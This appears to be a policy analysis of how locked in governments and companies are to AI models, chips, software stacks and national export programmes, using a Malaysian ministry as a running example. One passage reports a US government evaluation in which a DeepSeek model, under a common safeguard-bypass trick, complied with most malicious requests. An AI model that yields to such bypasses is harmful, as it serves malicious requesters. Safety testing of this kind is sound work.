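Memory may become a larger obstacle. Many assistants now store facts about their users, and an AI agent that works on long tasks builds up notes, unfinished jobs, permissions to use other systems, and corrections from staff. The Malaysian ministry, for example, might have an agent handle procurement for a year. Another model could read the agent's notes if they were text files on the ministry's own servers. But if the developer held the notes and offered no way to export them, the ministry would have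 to stay with that developer or start again without them. OpenRouter's figures don't show how common this is, because they count only tokens.

Some tools already make switching easier. Since October 2025 Anthropic has let people copy their stored memories from ChatGPT into Claude as ordinary text. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 and OpenAI later adopted, lets different models connect to the same databases and tools. But not everything transfers. A new model may misinterpret notes that worked well with the old one, and a customer who has paid to fine-tune a closed model can reuse the training examples but can't take the tuned model with them. The ministry could avoid much of this difficulty by keeping its agents' records in its own storage from the start.

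### Versions, developers and countries

Customers can almost never stay locked in to one version of a closed model, because the developer eventually turns it off. Zhang and colleagues looked at the retirement schedules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral and found that the median version stays in service for 16 months. These developers' customers have to retest their systems about that often anyway, and a government could introduce a new safety test at the same time. But a ministry can keep running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model for as long as it likes. A safety standard introduced in 2031 might then have to cover a 2026 model that nobody maintains.

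Lock-in to a developer is more plausible. Among programmers on OpenRouter, this lock-in looks weak, and a developer that fell behind would probably lose them within a year or so. Companies seem to change suppliers much less often, and stored memory could make them even more reluctant to switch. But the obstacles are mostly the costs of testing, legal work and rebuilding records, which a government could pay if it cared enough about a safety standard. These obstacles would make convergence slower and more expensive. The small agency in the example above would have no reason to pay by itself, so the government might have to cover its costs.

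Customers are locked in to a country's models only if every foreign alternative is too costly to switch to, and recent usage suggests otherwise. Chinese developers' share of tokens among OpenRouter's nine largest suppliers rose from 15 to 52 per cent in the year to April 2026, according to CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). Sacra also puts their share above half, but has it starting from about 2 per cent in mid-2025, so the size of the rise is unclear. Token shares overstate the shift in spending, because tokens from expensive suppliers can cost 10 to 30 times as much. Customers were also adding Chinese models more than replacing American ones. Taboga notes that use of closed models kept growing in the 18 months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

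A customer who picks a Chinese open-weight model doesn't have to use a Chinese cloud. Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models they tracked across hosting companies were available from at least two. Capacity can still run short, as when Moonshot had to temporarily stop taking new subscribers after it released Kimi K3. A ministry could download the model instead, but it would need enough chips to run it.

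National borders matter more because of law than because of switching costs. The June order covered two models from one company, but a broader order could cut a foreign government ministry off from several American developers on the same day, so using three of them would not protect it. The ministry's own government might also forbid Chinese models for sensitive work. In either case, rewriting the software could be the easy part, because the ministry would also need a change of policy, which it could not get by spending more on migration.

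## How hard is it to switch AI chips and the software tied to them?

When a customer changes models on OpenRouter, the company hosting the model manages the chips. The Malaysian ministry would own its chips, so if it replaced Huawei's with Nvidia's, or the other way round, it would also have to change the software that connects its models to the hardware.

### From a line of code to a chip

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a free software framework. Most of the computation in running a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, and one line of PyTorch can multiply two of them. PyTorch treats the multiplication as an operator, a named standard operation. It checks which kind of chip holds the numbers, then calls a kernel, a small program that carries out that operator on that kind of chip. The kernel cuts the tables into tiles that fit in the chip's fastest memory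 and fetches the next tile while the chip multiplies the current one.

The best size for a tile depends on the hardware. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes Huawei's Ascend chips as having one unit for multiplying matrices, another for simpler arithmetic and an engine for moving data. A kernel tuned to an Nvidia chip is no use on them, although the line of PyTorch that calls it can stay the same.

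Nvidia's kernels belong to CUDA, a programming platform that works only with Nvidia chips. Nvidia released it in 2007, when few scientists used graphics chips for research. According to McMahon's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, the company gave CUDA away, made it work on gaming cards that people already owned, and helped researchers adapt their programs. *Stack battles* (2026), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, estimates that Nvidia accounts for about half of the world's installed AI chips and as much as two thirds of their computing capacity.

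CUDA creates a switching cost, because a company that stops using it has to rewrite its CUDA code and check the results. It also creates a network effect, because other people's work makes Nvidia's chips more useful. Programmers optimise their code for the chips that most customers own, PyTorch's developers test new features on CUDA first, and users can usually find someone who has already solved their problem. A ministry could pay to rewrite its own code, but it couldn't buy nearly two decades of other people's libraries and forum posts. Bruegel puts Nvidia's chip margins at 70 to 80 per cent. That is consistent with lock-in, although a shortage of the best chips would also raise margins.

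### Huawei's way round CUDA

Huawei has been developing CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, since at least 2019. In August 2025 it said it would open CANN's source code, while CUDA's remains closed. Few developers want to learn a new system, so Huawei also wrote torch_npu, a plugin for PyTorch. When a program calls an operator, torch_npu sends the work to a CANN kernel. This makes torch_npu a gateway that lets programmers switch chips and keep most of their code.

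torch_npu doesn't carry everything across. It depends on CANN having a good kernel for each operator, and hand-written CUDA kernels still need replacing. In May 2025 McMahon also noted that it sat outside PyTorch's main code, so PyTorch's developers didn't automatically test their updates with it. Bruegel thinks that Chinese developers still have serious trouble with CANN, but the evidence it cites is a newspaper article from 2024.

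More recently, Yu set up two jobs on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. In one, a DeepSeek model marked twenty other models' answers to questions about values and safety. In the other, a model answered questions about images. Yu had to make twelve patches to the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running models, and turn off several features that speed it up. One fault corrupted the output without any error message. The chips also crashed under load, so Yu added a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure.

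Both jobs eventually worked, and the second matched or beat the original version's scores. Yu concludes that engineers' time, more than hardware, is the main cost of moving to such chips. Other users may find the move easier, because Yu picked demanding models and later software may have fixed some of the faults. The first job graded models including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, so Huawei chips have already helped to run a safety evaluation of American models.

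### What DeepSeek runs on Ascend

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, makes its models work on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The extent of its move to Huawei differs between training (setting a model's parameters) and inference (running the finished model). Training is harder to move because thousands of chips have to exchange data for weeks and keep the results accurate.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), offers evidence about switching chips for inference, but not for training. V4 divides most of its parameters into "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different chips, which spend a lot of time sending each other data. DeepSeek wrote a kernel that sends this data while the chips are calculating, and tested the method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. Ordinary inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as it did with strong alternatives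 that lacked the method. DeepSeek published only the CUDA version of the kernel, and the report's description of training refers to GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia makes.

Other groups have since trained V4 further on Ascend. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute used Ascend 910C chips to adapt the finished model to planning and scheduling problems. With the published recipe, the team used only 11.67 per cent of the chips' theoretical capacity for useful work. It raised this to 34.22 per cent by reorganising the job and rewriting kernels, partly with an AI agent. Adapting a finished model takes much less work than training one from scratch, and Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in June, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

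Inference has moved quickly to Huawei's Ascend chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released Ascend support for several of its kernel libraries at the end of September. By 1 December, DeepSeek was serving substantial traffic for a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on Ascend 950 chips, about three months after publishing that model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives a speed of about 138 tokens per second for each request, but this is DeepSeek's own figure and covers two hours in which the system had already processed and stored most of the input. The published code matters more for lock-in, because the same package also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so anyone who builds on it can use both makers' chips.

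DeepSeek may train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). The report originated with a Chinese newspaper that cited industry sources. *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) identifies the newspaper as STAR Market Daily. If V5 is trained on these chips and performs well, it will be much better evidence than any available now that a leading developer can do without Nvidia.

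Staying with Nvidia also takes work, because an unusual new model needs new kernels on every chip. When V4 came out in April, Nvidia's own inference software ran it badly, and engineers at the research firm SemiAnalysis had to repair part of the code. AMD's software also did badly in the first days but improved greatly within a month. Several Chinese chips supported V4 on its release day, whereas chips from makers other than Nvidia had usually lagged by months, according to TrendForce. The difficulty of switching is therefore the extra work it takes compared with staying, which shrinks when developers release kernels for several chips at once.

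### Can AI write the missing kernels?

If AI agents can write good kernels for any chip, they will remove much of the work of leaving CUDA. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 110 PyTorch operators and six hardware platforms: Nvidia, the Chinese makers Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two unnamed makers. The agents had 30 minutes per operator and wrote in Triton, a language that works on all six platforms. The benchmark counted a kernel as correct only if it passed every test, then compared its speed with that of PyTorch's existing version of the operator.

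The table compares Claude Code, a general coding agent using Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with AutoKernel, a specialised agent using Z.ai's GLM-5.0. A speed of 1 means as fast as the existing version, and the speeds include only kernels that the agent got right.

| Platform | Claude Code, correct | Claude Code, speed | AutoKernel, correct | AutoKernel, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 92% | 0.86 | 87% | 1.00 |
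| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% | 1.01 |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% | 0.99 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% | 1.01 |
| Anonymous A | 89% | 0.18 | 53% | 0.82 |
| Anonymous B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% | 1.00 |

Claude Code got 83 to 96 per cent of the 110 operators right, depending on the platform, so AI can already do much of the routine work of porting. On platforms other than Nvidia's, it needed 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens and took up to twice as long. But even the slowest platform took only 18 hours for all the operators, and the entire study cost about $20,000 in AI use, far less than a team of engineers would cost.

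AutoKernel, a specialised agent, scored 87 per cent on Nvidia chips but 25 per cent on Iluvatar's. Its specialisation may not be the main reason for the drop, because Claude Code with GLM-5.0 also scored only 37 per cent on Iluvatar. AKO4all, another specialised agent, scored 80 per cent with Opus 4.6. A stronger model seems to help a great deal on unfamiliar hardware, and Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.6.

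Speed is a harder problem. On Anonymous A, Claude Code's kernels ran at 18% of the speed of the existing ones. If a model spent a quarter of its running time in kernels that slowed down this much, the whole job would take about 2.1 times as long (0.75 + 0.25 / 0.18). A cloud company would then need about twice as many chips to serve the same customers. Correct but slow code may still be good enough for an evaluator who runs a safety test once and can wait, even if it is far too expensive for a company that serves millions of people.

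The 110 operators are also fairly easy. On Nvidia chips, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 92 per cent on these to 68 per cent on 50 specialised operators from vLLM, which include the attention kernels that large models rely on. Developers increasingly combine many simple operators into a few complicated kernels. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a type of layer that needs only 11 kernels when the model is writing its answer. An engineer who ports such a model has fewer kernels to write, but each is harder. Older chips can require extra steps. For example, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes custom kernels for AMD chips that have to unpack the model's compressed four-bit numbers before using them.

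Someone also has to check the translated code. In *Kaizen*, Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026) had AI models translate 16 scientific programs from CUDA to OpenMP, a programming standard that works on many makers' hardware. In a simulation of brain cells, the translation omitted the line that makes a cell rest after firing. The program still compiled and passed its developers' tests. The researchers found the error only by running the old and new programs on many inputs and comparing the results. The models they used were small and specialised, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the ministry would have the same reason to compare its old and new systems. It should also repeat its safety tests after changing chips, since a kernel error could alter a model's answers even if nobody had changed the model.

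### Hardware, buildings and people

AI can shorten the software work, but it can't speed up the delivery of new chips or recover the money spent on old ones. In 2025 the largest cloud companies spread the cost of most of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. Suppose the ministry buys $100 million of chips and expects them to last five years. If it replaces them after two years, it loses $60 million of their value, minus whatever it gets for selling them. After four years it loses $20 million, and after five nothing. In Arthur's model the cost of reversing a choice keeps rising, but the cost of replacing chips early falls to zero each time a set reaches the end of its expected life. Chips bought in 2026 would be due for replacement in 2031, when the imagined safety standard arrives.

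Owners of large data centres buy chips in batches, so the chips need replacing at different times. This prevents an owner from switching makers all at once, but it lets them install a new maker's chips beside the old ones and move work across gradually. Customers who rent computing power in bulk often sign contracts for several years and must pay whether or not they use it.

A data centre building can outlast several generations of chips, but its power supply limits the choice of hardware. Bruegel cites estimates that Huawei's systems need two to four times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same output. With a fixed power supply, a data centre that switched from Nvidia to Huawei would therefore do only a quarter to half as much work. Those estimates date from 2025, and Huawei's newer Ascend chips may do better. Power would be less of an obstacle in moving from Huawei to Nvidia, though either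 move could require different cooling and network equipment.

Chip factories take years to build, which matters mainly if many customers want to switch at once. Existing factories can't always make enough good chips to supply them, even if the software improves. Shan and Patel report that only a fraction of the Ascend 950's processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification, so Huawei sells the weaker ones as lesser versions.

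Staff need time to retrain, as typists did. In 2025 programmers using Ascend complained that they couldn't find answers to their problems online, and Huawei sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move code from CUDA, as McMahon describes. Huawei would struggle to do the same for hundreds of small agencies in dozens of countries. An agency that depends on visiting engineers may also find it hard to leave Huawei later, because its own staff never learned how the system works.

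### Who is locked in?

People who use a model through an online service are hardly locked in to the chips it runs on or the software tied to them, because their supplier can change the chips without telling users.

Most organisations that run a popular open-weight model on their own chips are only partly locked in. DeepSeek's code already supports chips from two makers, and other developers may follow. The Malaysian ministry could probably move such a model within months if it had good engineers and could buy the chips. An organisation with years of its own CUDA code would find switching harder, as would a small one that can't afford to retest its programs.

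Lock-in is strongest in training, but not every developer is locked in. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs itself, and Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Companies of that size can spread the cost of rewriting kernels over a large amount of computing. A university laboratory does too little computing to do the same, so it will probably stay with Nvidia as long as most published code is written for CUDA.

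China's move towards Huawei is evidence that customers can leave CUDA, but much weaker evidence that they would choose to, because US export controls and Chinese procurement policy have pushed developers towards Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel note that DeepSeek can't buy all the computing power it needs, and they expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's stack by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek is also helping to design Huawei's future chips, according to two people cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*. If each company fits its products to the other's, DeepSeek's models could become harder to run well on Nvidia hardware, and DeepSeek could become locked in to Huawei instead.

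The ministry could keep its Huawei hardware and comply with a shared safety standard unless the standard depends on features built into the chip. If it did have to change chips, switching would probably be expensive and take a few years, mostly spent waiting for the next purchase.

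## Are countries being bound to an American or a Chinese AI stack?

The American and Chinese governments both want other countries to depend on their technology. Washington uses an export programme, a coalition and licensing rules, while Beijing relies more on low prices and free downloads. Few buyers seem to have taken a whole stack from either.

### The American packages

President Trump ordered the American AI export programme in July 2025 and the Commerce Department launched it that October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The department's call for proposals (Federal Register, 2026) says the programme should extend American leadership and "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". An official quoted in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for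 American AI Exports* (2026) wanted the world's next AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values".

To take part, a group of companies had to offer a full stack, from hardware to applications. Under the call, a package's hardware is presumed to serve the national interest if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value is American. The group can't include any company based in or controlled from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. It also can't offer a Chinese open-weight model, even if an American company runs it. As an exception, Commerce may let a foreign company supply most of the hardware or the model in its home market.

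American officials promote the approved packages to foreign buyers, review their export licences faster and refer them for federal finance, but the call does not guarantee a licence or a loan.

Companies submitted 78 applications to the American AI Exports program, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). In mid-November the Commerce Department approved 33 packages led by 19 companies, and Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) lists some of the companies. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one package, a cloud service from the software company Salesforce with AI agents that can use Salesforce's own models or other companies'. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the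 US government's new official term for AI.) A foreign ministry could buy this "full stack" without owning any chips.

The call requires sellers to offer all five layers "even if any individual transaction later uses only a subset", so buyers don't have to take the full stack. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal without offering a full stack.

The packages are less than three weeks old, so they have no real sales record. The biggest recent agreements between governments have been about chips. On 23 November the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 200,000 are for data centres there run by American companies, and the rest are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. According to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026),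 the deal has strict security requirements, including limits on physical and remote access and checks on customers' identity. These rules attached to the chips govern who may use the hardware. The announcement doesn't mention rules on which models Qatar may run or how anyone should test them.

It is also unclear how much difference the programme makes. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Such deals would raise the programme's export total without tying the buyer any more closely to American technology.

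The White House said the packages would include standards as well as technology, MeriTalk reported. But the standards in the call for proposals cover cybersecurity, and a package may follow either American ones or "comparable frameworks appropriate to the target markets". Since a buyer can keep its own security framework, the programme is only weak evidence that a stack brings its home country's safety rules with it.

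### Pax Silica and the rule on remote access

Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, has expanded its membership and activities. The EU signed its declaration in June 2026, according to Caixin Global. It didn't have to give up its own AI law to join. In August, the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

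Washington may be starting to ask countries to choose between the United States and China. Caixin Global reports that in May the Trump administration assured Singapore, a founding member, that joining didn't require such a choice. In August Singapore received a letter telling it to choose. American officials have also reportedly warned signatories of a separate American statement on AI that they can't also belong to China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China gathered 29 countries in Shanghai in July to set up that organisation.

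Washington could harm shared standards more by enforcing this kind of exclusivity than by any sale of chips. 5G stayed a single standard partly because American and Chinese engineers kept attending the same committees. Governments that can't join the same organisations will find it harder to learn what the others would accept, whatever hardware they own.

The newest American measure, a rule on renting chips, took effect on 19 November. In May, according to Quartz (2026), the Commerce Department reminded sellers that Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy advanced American chips, even through a subsidiary abroad. But those companies could still rent the same chips in another country's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that rents a "significant"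 amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, enough to serve many customers but far fewer than developers use to train a leading model.

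The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because American officials think chips sent there are more likely to end up in Chinese hands. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. The bureau says it may impose import restrictions or tighter export controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

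American policy has changed so often that buyers can't rely on it for long. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that system, and it repealed the system in the November rule. In July 2026 the administration allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there to receive AI chips without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). Washington can use a licensing rule to cut a country off overnight, but it can withdraw the rule just as quickly. The lock-in in Arthur's model is quite different because it gets harder to reverse with every new user.

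### China's offer

China has far fewer chips to sell than the United States. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* estimates that in 2027 China could make enough processors for between 1.2 million and about 6 million of Huawei's Ascend chips, depending on how many processors are usable and how much factory capacity Huawei gets. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips in the year to September 2025. A shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need could reduce Huawei's output further, and Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can make. Huawei has reportedly tried to export small numbers to the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but Rhodium Group says those efforts "fizzled under the threat of US backlash".

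Chinese companies have had more success abroad with cheap open-weight models. Customers can keep a downloaded model for good, so these models appeal to governments worried about dependence but do little to tie those governments to China. The ties are a little stronger for companies that sell access to the models. For example, a company that offers Kimi K3 and has more than $20 million in annual sales must negotiate terms with the model's developer, Moonshot AI.

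The Chinese government wants the full AI stack at home. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of 70 per cent penetration for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027. Rhodium Group considers the target vague but thinks it shows the government's priorities. Chinese companies can perfect a system in their huge home market, then sell it abroad and use its success to shape international technical standards. They are already strong in mobile networks and device manufacturing, so they could supply connected factories, robots and vehicles to countries that are trying to industrialise. Rhodium Group also suggests that Chinese suppliers might bundle data centres with clean energy equipment to make up for chips that use more electricity.

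Chinese lock-in seems most plausible in manufacturing. A ministry can quickly delete a model, but a manufacturer whose robots, sensors and private 5G network all come from Chinese suppliers would have to stop production to replace them. Lock-in may therefore affect safety standards for industrial robots more than those for chatbots.

### Do buyers take whole stacks?

Many users of Chinese models outside China run them on American hardware, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026). American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than half of the cloud market. American-owned data centres rent capacity to companies that host models for others, and many of those companies offer Chinese models because customers want them. At least 16 providers headquartered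 outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia publishes material to help customers run Chinese models on its chips.

DeepSeek also serves that model on Huawei's chips in China. A customer in Brazil and one in Beijing can use the same model on rival hardware, so the American and Chinese stacks are not completely separate.

Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick regard this as a problem for Washington, because American success in chips helps Chinese models to spread. But it is probably good for shared safety standards, because Amazon has to obey American and European law whichever model it hosts. A regulator could therefore ask Amazon for a test or an incident report without Beijing's help. This would not cover customers who download the model and run it themselves.

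The number of providers shows that Chinese models are widely available, but not how many customers use them. Chinese models' large share of the tokens on OpenRouter suggests that many do, at least among programmers. Mixing American and Chinese technology is less common inside China, where Chinese models increasingly run on Chinese chips.

The article in Caixin Global explains this pattern by arguing that a layer can split between rival powers if one government can control who gets it. Advanced chips come from a few factories, so officials can count them and stop shipments. A model's weights are a file, and after a developer publishes them, a government would have to police every company and programmer to keep them out. Other developers can also train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation, which is hard to detect. The article therefore predicts that the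 two chip industries will develop separate technical standards but the models will not.

I expect the argument to hold for models that are already public. It is less convincing for future ones, because Chinese developers could stop publishing their weights, or Beijing could tell them to. Customers would keep the old weights, but on OpenRouter even a leading version loses most of its share within a year. A government can also keep a foreign model out of its own offices by forbidding its ministries to buy it, without having to police every programmer.

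Rhodium Group starts further down, with the materials and electricity that chips and data centres need. It compares China with a group it calls the G7+, which consists of the G7, the whole EU and six other economies, including Taiwan and South Korea:

| Layer | Who is ahead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China, by a long way | China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic materials |
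| Energy | China | China could power more than twice as much data-centre capacity as the United States in 2030, if both used American hardware |
| Semiconductors | G7+, by a long way | TSMC's capacity for chips below 7 nanometres is over 11 times Huawei and SMIC's capacity at 7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+, by a long way | American companies spent ten times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2025 |

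An "American" stack thus contains chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines, as well as magnets and refined metals from China. Rhodium Group thinks only China has a credible path to supplying nearly every part of a stack by itself. A country that signs up for the American stack joins a network of suppliers that depend on each other and on China.

### Sovereign systems

The sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 alarmed governments that depend on American models. Rhodium Group describes a backlash from industry and middle powers, who concluded that Washington could cut off a closed model at any time. It also says companies are moving to a mix of closed models for the hardest work, cheap open-weight models for routine tasks, and their own machines for confidential data.

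Governments in Europe, Britain and India have all put money into domestic AI, but much of it came before the withdrawal:

- The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres in February 2025. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act and a wider technology package did arrive in June 2026, but officials can't have drafted laws of that size in response to an order issued the same month.
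- Britain set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025. Its most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI, runs on Nvidia chips.
- India approved a national AI programme worth about $1.25 billion in March 2024, and a year later chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national model. Companies have also announced nearly 20 gigawatts of data centres there since 2025, by Rhodium Group's count, and American cloud companies are among the largest investors.

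The withdrawal strengthened the case for these programmes, but it can't explain budgets that governments had already approved. The EU also joined Pax Silica in the same month as the withdrawal, which it would be unlikely to do if it were about to abandon American technology. A ministry cancelling an American contract after June, citing fear of another cut-off, would be more convincing evidence.

Fear of dependence can still weaken lock-in to a foreign supplier. A ministry that worries about losing access has a reason to keep a second model ready and store its records on its own machines. Those precautions also make it cheaper to change systems to meet a new safety standard. Washington's threats may therefore be undermining its own export programme, since a buyer that fears losing access will avoid relying on a single package.

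But a government can also respond by building everything itself, which increases the number of separate systems. If regulators have to negotiate mutual recognition in pairs, two blocs need one agreement, while twenty countries with their own systems need 190 (20 × 19 / 2). A single shared standard therefore becomes more useful but harder to negotiate. A government that has paid for a national model may also hesitate to approve a test that the model would fail.

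That calculation probably exaggerates the problem. Most national systems use Nvidia chips, and many national models are adapted from the same few open-weight models. Regulators could share their tests of an original model and then examine only what each country changed. They would have to examine the changes carefully, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards.

### Malaysia, layer by layer

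Malaysia already buys from both sides:

| Layer | American or European | Chinese | Malaysian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Huawei, under evaluation | None in large-scale use |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft | Alibaba, Huawei | YTL |
| Models | Gemini, GPT | DeepSeek, Qwen | ILMU |
| 5G networks | Ericsson | Huawei, ZTE | None |

The conglomerate YTL runs an AI cloud on Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor. Telekom Malaysia, which manages the government's project, has had a harder choice since the November rule. Sellers now need a licence from Washington to sell it advanced American chips, while an American company with a data centre in Malaysia can get the same chips without one. The rule therefore pushes the government towards renting from an American company or buying from Huawei. Buying from Huawei might delay YTL's next Nvidia delivery, and Rhodium Group thinks the fear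 of losing American chips is a strong deterrent.

Malaysia has already adopted some American rules into law along with American chips. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export or tranship advanced American AI chips. This is evidence for bundling, though the permit controls where chips go and does not address model safety.

**Cloud.** Amazon opened a group of data centres in Malaysia in 2024 and Microsoft did so in 2025, while Alibaba has operated there since 2017. Chinese companies also rent computing power from data centres in Johor. Operators that were already supplying them with more than the threshold must obtain an American licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing future shipments. If some of the Chinese companies leave, the chips they were using could become available to Malaysian customers, and the ministry could rent American hardware already in the country.

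The ministry has the most freedom in choosing models and applications. YTL launched ILMU, a model built for Malay and local dialects, in August 2025. Anyone can download DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models. In 2025 the government also began giving Google's Gemini assistant to about 445,000 civil servants. These choices don't depend on who wins the chip contract, except that the ministry couldn't install Google's or Anthropic's leading models on its own Huawei machines, because those companies don't publish the weights.

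**Networks.** Malaysia's first 5G network uses equipment from Sweden's Ericsson. The operator building the second chose Huawei and ZTE. Phones work on both networks because 5G is a shared standard, so the government could divide the work between rival suppliers without making the networks incompatible for users.

If Telekom Malaysia buys from Huawei, officials could soon be using a Chinese model on Chinese chips for confidential files and Google's assistant for everything else. Any safety standard Malaysia adopted would have to work for both.

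## Which safety standards depend on the platform, and can they be carried across?

A safety standard that covered both Huawei's chips and Google's assistant might ask the Malaysian government's suppliers for a few documents. It might also require a feature that only one of them has. Seven common kinds of standard differ widely in what they need from the platform:

| Standard | Real example | What a foreign platform would have to change |
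|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California's rule for large developers | Write the document |
| Report incidents | The same law's 15-day deadline for critical incidents | Set up a reporting procedure |
| Run evaluations | US government tests of DeepSeek's models | Nothing if the weights are public, otherwise give testers access |
| Control what a model says or does | California's rules for companion chatbots | Filters, and sometimes the model's training |
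| Label AI-made content | China's labelling rules | Add hidden data to each file |
| Identify AI agents | The signatures that ChatGPT's agent adds to web requests | Create keys and sign requests |
| Verify chips | Nvidia's signed hardware reports | The chip itself |

### Duties that fit any platform

California's publishing and reporting duties fall on companies, so a developer can carry them out whatever chips or model it uses. A Chinese company might dislike reporting its failures to an American state, but it wouldn't have to retrain its models to do so. Chinese researchers already write similar documents. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing severe AI risks in July 2025.

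Evaluators need access to the model. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of three DeepSeek models. It had downloaded the weights and run them on its own servers, so it didn't need DeepSeek's help. When the testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Part of that gap may come from filters, which a developer can put around a model it hosts but not around one that others download. Still, the centre was able to run the same tests on a rival country's models as on American ones. A foreign institute that wanted to test Google's or Anthropic's best model would need the company's permission, and granting it is a policy decision.

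### Rules on behaviour

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbot companies to give users they know to be minors a reminder at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Companies must also have a protocol to stop their chatbots from encouraging suicide.

An application can give the reminder with a timer, whichever model it uses. Preventing harmful replies is harder, because people in distress express themselves in many ways. The developer can train the model to respond well, or the host can add a filter, a second model that screens the conversation. A filter is much quicker to change than a model's training, and a local company can add one to a foreign model. But filters can block harmless requests, as Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 did. A filter that works in English may fail in Malay, so the Malaysian ministry would need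 its own tests.

### Standards that need matching technology

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require companies to put hidden data in AI-made files, including a statement that AI made the file, the provider's name or code, and a reference number. Many Western companies use a different format, Content Credentials, in which software attaches a signed record of how someone made or edited the file. An image can carry both, so a company that sells in both markets needs only a modest change to its software. Platforms must also read both formats, because a website that looks only for the Chinese data will treat an image with only Content Credentials as unlabelled. Even then, a screenshot of a labelled image will lack the data from both formats.

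Agent identity works in a similar way. When ChatGPT's agent visits a website, it signs its requests with a private key, and the website checks the signature against a public key OpenAI has posted online. Another company could do the same within weeks. It would then have to persuade websites to trust its keys, since a website that accepts only OpenAI's keys will reject an agent from Alibaba.

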